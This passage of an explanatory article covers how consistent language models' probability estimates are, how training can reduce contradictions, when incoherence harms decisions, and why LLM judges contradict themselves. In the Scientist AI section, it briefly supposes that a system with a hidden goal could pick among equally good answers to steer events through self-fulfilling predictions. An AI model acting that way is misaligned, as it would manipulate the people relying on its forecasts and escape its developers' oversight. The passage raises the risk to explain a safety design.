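Dragonevskiy also trained models with the calibration term but no adversary. The profit from negation pairs fell from 0.282 to 0.118, because the term pushes a statement and its negation towards opposite answers. Adding the adversary removed nearly all of the remaining profit. With the calibration term alone, the profit across formats did not fall, so the agreement between formats came from the adversary.

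The method also worked on Phi-3.5, a model from a different family. The trained model was still much more consistent than the control when the questions used a Russian phrase for "it is false that" not used in training, although less so than with the familiar phrase. In another test, a small neural network took over the adversary's role of finding profitable bets, which were mixed with decoys. It learned to put 75% of its stake on the genuine bets, up from about half. This matters because ordinary text doesn't label which statements are logically linked.

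On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, training reduced the median profit on negation pairs from 0.118 to zero, but one of four runs fell to near-chance accuracy on facts. Four more runs with either a weaker adversary or a stronger calibration term avoided this. Each setting had only two runs, so the fix is promising but not well established.

Before any of this training, the 7-billion-parameter model already looked nearly coherent on most tests within one format. Dragonevskiy scored how decisive its answers were, from 0 for a probability of 50% to 1 for complete certainty, and the scores were close to 1 almost everywhere. Even the tenth percentile was at least 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 5% or 95%. Answers near 0 or 1 make many coherence tests easy to pass, so the model's low incoherence is weak evidence of good judgment. Extreme confidence is not an inevitable result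 of instruction training, since SmolLM3, a model from another family, was much more confident about real things than invented ones.

### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Training a model to estimate probabilities more accurately can also make its estimates more coherent, even if the training never checks them against each other. True probabilities are coherent, so estimates that are closer to them should contradict each other less.

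*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to answer questions about future events and state the probability, q, that each answer was right. Other language models generated the 52,183 questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine, from about 248,000 news articles. Qwen3-8B earned 1 − (1 − q)² if its answer was right and −q² if it was wrong, plus a separate reward for a right answer.

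The separate reward is needed because the first part gives a model little reason to search for unlikely answers. A model that has probability p of being right, and reports p, earns p² on average from the first part. Improving its chances from 5% to 10% would add only 0.0075. If a right answer also earns one extra point, the same improvement adds 0.0575. The extra point does not depend on q, so the model still earns the most on average by reporting its true probability. In the researchers' tests, rewarding accuracy alone made calibration worse, while using only the first part reduced exploration on hard questions.

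The trained model matched much larger commercial models of the time on events from May to August 2025. Its average arbitrage violation fell by 15%, but its violations of the negation rule became worse. The training may not have exercised that rule, because the model always proposed an answer and never had to judge both a statement and its negation. Rewarding accuracy can reduce incoherence overall, but it doesn't ensure that any particular rule will hold.

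### The Scientist AI objective

LawZero's Scientist AI would combine both aims in one training objective. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) states that the loss must be zero for exactly one set of answers, the Bayesian posterior, and positive for all others. The posterior consists of the probabilities that follow from a fixed starting distribution and a fixed data set. These probabilities are coherent because they all come from a single distribution.

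Requiring one particular set of answers is much stricter than requiring coherence. A model that answers 50% to every statement and its negation satisfies the complement rule, but its loss under the stricter requirement would still be positive wherever the evidence supports a different number. In principle, this rules out the collapse in Dragonevskiy's first experiment.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a safety reason for having only one solution. If several answers were equally good, a system with a hidden goal could choose among them to influence events, for example through a self-fulfilling prophecy. Contradictory questions allow this because the probability of B given A is P(A and B)/P(A), which is 0/0 when A is impossible, so any answer fits. The developers therefore have to keep such questions out.

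The system treats most text as evidence that someone made a claim. If an author writes that a compound is toxic, the data show only that the author wrote this. A component called the Explainer has to propose "the compound is toxic" as one possible explanation, along with any others it finds. The Predictor estimates how likely each explanation is and how likely the answer would be if that explanation were true, and can then average over the explanations.

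The loss penalises inconsistencies among these probabilities. A plausible explanation that does not support the system's conclusion should therefore raise the loss. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Predictor might still contain information that it cannot express in words and that would not appear in any explanation.

Exact posteriors are usually impossible to compute, and Bengio and colleagues expect that a real Predictor will never be perfectly consistent. They prove that with enough training, the Predictor will very rarely be almost certain when the posterior is not. But the proof assumes that training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on nearly all questions, and most of the guarantee follows directly from this assumption. The paper presents requirements and proofs for the system, but key assumptions still need to be tested in a working version.

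Potash's October 2026 study shows what such training would have to improve. None of the seven models it tested had been trained this way. Averaging over explanations reduced the mean error for only three, by at most 0.07 in log-odds. When DeepSeek V4-Pro's direct answer differed greatly from its average over explanations, its largest errors were in the probabilities of the explanations. These errors averaged 1.06 in log-odds, compared with 0.63 for the probabilities of the answer given each explanation.

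## Which violations matter when an AI's judgment is used

Repairing every contradiction in a model's answers would take a lot of work, and many contradictions do no harm. The harm depends on how people use the probabilities. A user may compare one probability with a threshold, put several into a calculation, or let other people decide how to word the question. Different violations matter for each use, so a model with a good average coherence score can still be a poor choice for a particular job.

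### Yes/no decisions

Suppose an engineer can inspect a machine for €100 and thereby prevent a breakdown that would cost €1,000. Inspection pays if the probability of a breakdown is above 10%. If the engineer relies on a model with incoherent probabilities, the decision can depend on which question the engineer asks. The model gives a 6% probability when asked whether the machine will break down, so the engineer does nothing, but it gives 85% when asked whether the machine will keep running, which implies a 15% chance of a breakdown and leads the engineer to inspect it.

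If the two answers were 40% and 45%, they would sum to 0.85 instead of 0.91, which is further from the coherent total of 1. But they imply breakdown probabilities of 40% and 55%, and the engineer would inspect the machine at either one. In general, if a model gives A the probability a and "not A" the probability b, the incoherence affects the decision only when the threshold for acting lies between a and 1 − b.

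For this use, an evaluator should count how often negating or rewording a question changes the action at the threshold the user will apply. Ranking systems by this count can give a different order from ranking them by the size of their violations. In the study by Li and colleagues, violations of the complement rule above 0.1 were more common for Jev than for the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B stated. But at a threshold of 0.5, Jev accepted both a label and its negation, or rejected both, in 32 of the 480 pairs, compared with 57 for Qwen. Of the 31 pairs in which Jev accepted both, 22 involved labels that it had given a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The order could change again at a threshold of 0.1.

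A changed action can cost little. If the engineer makes the wrong choice, the average loss is €1,000 times the difference between the true probability and 10%. With a true probability of 11%, failing to inspect costs only €10 on average. Such a change may still be unfair when the decision concerns people, because two applicants with identical cases could get different results.

A small violation doesn't change a decision when the probabilities are far from the threshold. If a model gives 3% for rain and 95% for no rain, the chance of rain is either 3% or 5%, depending on which answer is used. Someone who takes an umbrella only when the chance is above 30% will leave it at home either way.

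### Calculations with several probabilities

Small violations can add up when software combines many answers. Suppose a building project needs five approvals, and a model gives each one a 95% chance, assuming the earlier ones succeed. Multiplying these gives the project a 77% chance, but the model answers 60% when asked directly about the whole project. A company that requires at least 70% would go ahead if its software multiplied the five answers, but not if it used the direct answer. Yet the two results would roughly agree if the model had given each approval 90% instead of 95%, because five probabilities of 90% multiply to about 60%.

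Random errors partly cancel in such a product, and averaging over several wordings reduces them further. Persistent errors remain, so Potash considers them the more serious failure for a system that combines judgments. In that study, large gaps between a direct answer and a combined one also tended to come with large errors.

It also matters whether the persistent errors are all in the same direction. Suppose software asks an AI whether each of 1,000 documents belongs to each of three exclusive categories, then adds up the probabilities to plan how many staff each category needs. Jev's probabilities for three exclusive labels summed to 1.14 on average, so with a similar bias the software would plan for 1,140 documents in total. Adding more documents would not help, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out.

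The persistent errors that Potash measured mostly pointed in different directions on different items, so they would largely cancel in a total over 1,000 documents. They could still cause a wrong decision about any one document.

Jev's multiple-choice answers avoid this excess, but Li and colleagues warn against mixing answers from different formats in one decision rule. Rescaling Jev's yes/no probabilities to sum to 1 did not bring them closer to its multiple-choice probabilities. TypeSafe itself advises users not to apply a threshold tuned on one format to the other.

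### When someone else words the question

Random variation is harmful when the person who words the question wants a particular answer. Suppose a lender accepts loan applications that a model scores at 0.60 or more. One applicant's score averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.04 across different wordings of the same facts. If the applicant can try ten wordings and submit the one that scores highest, that score will average about 0.61. Errors that would cancel in a long calculation remain here because the applicant keeps only the favourable ones.

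The average violation is therefore a poor guide to this risk. An evaluator needs to know the largest difference a determined person could find. Random testing tends to underestimate that difference, as Fluri and colleagues found with a chess program.

*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) measured how much scores depend on how a task is presented, using 1,500 cases per task. A change labelled "reader feedback" raised Jev's scores for helpfulness by 16.5 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for another model, Clef Flash. For humour, the same change raised Jev's scores by 4.0 points and Clef Flash's by 7.3. A model whose scores are less sensitive than another's to a change of presentation on one task may therefore be more sensitive on a different task.

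Some of these shifts could be reasonable, since feedback from readers may be evidence about a text. But using a rating scale with seven levels lowered Jev's humour scores by 7.6 points, even after the researchers converted all scores to a common scale, and the number of levels is not evidence about the text.

### Judges whose ratings contradict their choices

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers. The judge either rates each answer separately or chooses the better of two. A judge that rates X above Y should also choose X over Y. This requirement is similar to coherence for probabilities, although ratings are not probabilities.

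Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with 13 judges and 650 questions. In the easy version, the six answers to each question came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge rated every answer twice, and the researchers checked whether the answer with the higher average rating also won when the judge compared two answers directly. They also checked whether the verdict stayed the same when the order of the two answers was reversed. These are the results for four of the judges, all of which have since been superseded.

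| Judge | Ratings match choices, easy | Ratings match choices, hard | Verdict changes with order, easy | Verdict changes with order, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 77.7% | 41.5% | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.5% | 32.5% | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 67.3% | 40.5% | 16.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 40.3% | 22.1% | 57.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected by the order of the answers, but its ratings and choices matched each other less often than GPT-5-Chat's did. So passing one consistency test is only weak evidence that a model will pass another.

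The figures for the hard version look worse than chance, since two coin tosses agree half the time. Ties probably explain this. If a judge gives two answers the same rating and then prefers one of them, the ratings did not predict its choice. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) explicitly counts such cases as conflicts. By that definition, GPT-4o's ratings on a five-point scale conflicted with its choices in 28.0% of pairs.

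A judge that gives two good answers 4 out of 5 and slightly prefers one of them has hardly contradicted itself, because a five-point scale is too coarse to show the difference. Wang and colleagues therefore had the judges use a 100-point scale and averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. This reduced the conflicts to 22.6% for GPT-4o and from 23.3% to 14.9% for Llama 3.1 70B, so coarse ratings accounted for some of the conflicts but not most of them.

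*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared GPT-5's ratings of single answers and its direct choices between two answers with reference scores on 7,000 pairs. GPT-5 rated answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Its ratings tied in 59.8% of pairs, and its direct choices tied in 3.9%. On the 3,662 pairs where the ratings tied but the reference scores differed, the direct choices were 78.5% accurate, so GPT-5 could often tell which answer was better even when it rated both the same.

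Tied ratings can lower answer quality when a program generates several answers and shows the user only the best. Landesberg gives the example of four answers with quality scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge rates them all equally, the program has to pick at random, and the average quality is 0.74. On 5,000 real prompts with four answers each, choosing by GPT-5's ratings achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

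The same ratings may be good enough for comparing two models' average quality over thousands of prompts. Direct choices are also not always better than ratings. When Landesberg accounted for the number of tokens, comparing every pair among four answers did worse than rating them.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that contribute most to inconsistency scores often matter least for recovering a ranking, because the answers being compared are nearly equal in quality. This resembles the inspection at 11%, where a wrong decision does little harm. But if all the answers come from one model, most pairs are close, so inconsistent verdicts on close pairs matter when a program has to pick among those answers. Landesberg found that adding deliberately bad answers to the test raised GPT-5's share of the possible improvement from 21.0% to 67.2%, although its ability to distinguish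 the good answers had not changed.

### Forecasts that are possible but implausible

A set of forecasts can obey every rule of probability and still mislead its user. In the example from FutureSearch, the two forecasts were 8% for a Russian invasion of any European country other than Ukraine and 7% for an invasion of Austria. A government planning its defence budget might find the first number useful, but a company that used the second to decide whether to insure a factory in Vienna would probably pay far too much. A sensible correction would raise the 8% slightly and lower the 7% a lot.

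When FutureSearch had a language model make such repairs to the forecasts of its nine agents, it generally made smaller changes to those of the more accurate agents. It worked through the forecasts in date order and used only questions that the agent could already have seen. The agents had researched their questions on a frozen copy of the web, so they could not look up the outcomes. The changes averaged 0.96 percentage points per question for the most accurate agent, built on Claude Opus 5, and 2.04 points for the least accurate, built on Claude Sonnet 5.

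The repairs improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, but only four of the gains were statistically clear. Those four ranged from 0.0017 to 0.0031, while Opus 5 gained 0.0003. The gains are small, but only about 0.003 separated the second-placed agent from the fourth. Agents whose forecasts needed larger changes tended to gain more.

FutureSearch was assessing its own method and used only nine agents, several of them variants of the same model. In eight revisions, the reviewing model recorded a different number from the one in its reasoning, and FutureSearch corrected these by hand. Opus 5's training data ran until May 2026, close to the dates of the questions, but FutureSearch looked for signs that the training data included the outcomes and found none.

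The reviewing model's own knowledge could even explain all these results. If the model were a good forecaster and simply moved every forecast towards its own estimate, it would change inaccurate agents' forecasts the most and improve their Brier scores, without comparing any forecasts with each other. FutureSearch could test this by showing the reviewing model each forecast alone. If the scores improved just as much, the gains would not be due to consistency.

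FutureSearch also recommends the score for questions about the distant future, where nobody can check accuracy in time. This is reasonable because the score can be calculated without knowing outcomes, but the supporting evidence comes from questions that resolved within weeks or months.

### Is it better to be less incoherent?

Philosophers have asked a similar question about people, who cannot be perfectly coherent either. Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* that less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.7 and "not A" 0.6, then moves halfway to the nearest coherent pair, to 0.625 and 0.525. The profit a bettor can guarantee against the forecaster falls from 0.15 to 0.075 per unit staked. The total squared error falls too, by 0.034, whether or not A is true. Staffel and Glauber De Bona proved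 that there is always a way to approach coherence that brings both benefits.

Other ways of moving toward coherence do not guarantee a lower error. The forecaster could become fully coherent by lowering the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.4 and leaving the probability of not-A at 0.6, but if A is true, the total squared error rises from 0.45 to 0.72. The theorem covers only comparisons between a forecaster and certain improved versions of it. It does not imply that the less incoherent of two language models is more accurate, which only experiments like the comparisons with Brier scores can establish.

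Better accuracy does not guarantee better actions, either. For the machine given a 6% chance of breaking down and an 85% chance of running on, the nearest coherent pair is 10.5% and 89.5%. The correction reduces the total squared error whether or not the machine breaks down, but it moves the breakdown probability across the engineer's threshold. If the machine would have kept running anyway, acting on the more accurate numbers loses €100. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek examines whether Staffel's approach explains how moving towards coherence makes credences better at guiding action, and argues that the approach needs a small adjustment.

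Researchers also disagree about how to measure incoherence. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (Staffel, 2015) compares measures based on coherent subsets of credences, on Dutch book losses and on the distance to the nearest coherent credences. Staffel prefers one of the Dutch book measures and a distance measure that corresponds to it.

The limit placed on a bettor's stakes can change which of two models counts as more incoherent. Suppose one model gives 0.55 to both a statement and its negation, while another gives 0.13 to each of ten cases of which exactly one is true. If the stakes may sum to at most 1, the bettor's guaranteed profits are 0.05 and 0.03, so the first model is more incoherent. If each stake may be as large as 1, the profits are 0.10 and 0.30, so the second model is more incoherent. The first measure suits someone who relies on one answer, while the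 second, which equals the total change needed to make the probabilities coherent, suits someone who adds the answers up.

A low score can also be due to luck. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) points out that Bayesian updating can make an incoherent person's credences more or less coherent, depending on the evidence. Suppose a model gives a patient a 2% chance of having a rare disease and a 99% chance of not having it, which sum to 1.01. A test result then favours the disease by 100 to 1, and the model applies Bayes' rule to each answer separately. The answers become 67% and 50%, which sum to 1.17. If the result had counted equally strongly against the disease, the sum would have been almost exactly 1.

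A violation that is harmless today may therefore affect a decision after the next test. In this example, the log-odds give an earlier warning. They sum to 0.70 rather than zero before the test, and the sum stays the same after either result because Bayes' rule adds to one log-odds value exactly what it subtracts from the other.

### If nobody is betting

Acting on incoherent probabilities can cause a sure loss even without a bettor who trades against every answer, whom users of AI systems seldom face. Suppose a fruit grower asks a model about frost tonight. The model gives frost a probability of 0.7, so the grower pays €650 for heaters that would save €1,000 worth of fruit if there is frost. In another conversation, the model gives a frost-free night a probability of 0.6, so the grower also pays €550 for a stall that would earn €1,000 at a night market, which closes if there is frost. Each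 purchase looks worthwhile at the probability the model gave for it. But together they cost €1,200 and return €1,000 whether or not there is frost, so the grower loses €200.

The loss is certain only because the grower acts on both answers. Someone who uses just one may still make a bad decision, but incoherence alone does not show which answer would lead to it. The objection is therefore stronger for isolated forecasts than for software that makes many connected decisions.

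### Coherent and wrong

Another objection is that coherent beliefs can be completely wrong. Andrews agrees that a model could satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still have terrible beliefs and goals. FutureSearch replies that if each forecast in a set is reasonable on its own, it is hard for the set to be both coherent and wrong, because the errors would have to be coordinated.

A single mistaken premise can make an agent's errors consistent with each other, even if nothing coordinates them deliberately. An agent that wrongly believes two countries have signed a ceasefire will give low probabilities to new attacks, further casualties and more refugees. These forecasts are consistent, and each is reasonable given the premise. A model reviewing them for plausibility would find the error only if it had information that there was no ceasefire.

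Judges can be consistently wrong too. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small models rate the same answers three times. Llama 3 8B repeated its ratings exactly 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 92.3%, but Llama's ratings agreed less with human ratings. For mathematics, the correlation with human ratings was 0.03 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen. Repeating an answer is easier than being coherent across different questions, but the example shows that stability alone is weak evidence that a judge is right.

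A contradiction shows that a judge has made an error, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. If a judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, at least one verdict is wrong. Feng and colleagues calculate how many of a judge's verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, and point out that the judge must have made at least that many errors. A judge that ranked every answer in the reverse of the correct order would need no changes, because its ranking would be consistent even though every verdict was wrong.

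### Answers given in different roles

Andrews doubts that an optimistic investor's answers should agree with a cautious regulator's. That doubt is reasonable when a user asks for both to see a range of opinions, because the user then wants the answers to differ.

The disagreement becomes a problem when software treats both answers as the model's credence. Some systems assign one model several roles, such as researcher, critic and planner, and combine the results. If the researcher supplied the probability of frost and the planner the probability of a frost-free night, the fruit grower would still be certain to lose €200. The disagreement would be justified only if the roles gave the model different information about the weather.

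Contradictions between answers given in the same role still matter. Andrews cites a finding by Wen that giving models the persona of an economist or a biotechnology expert made their choices between goods substantially less consistent. A developer who adds a persona to improve a model's tone should therefore repeat the coherence tests with that persona in place.
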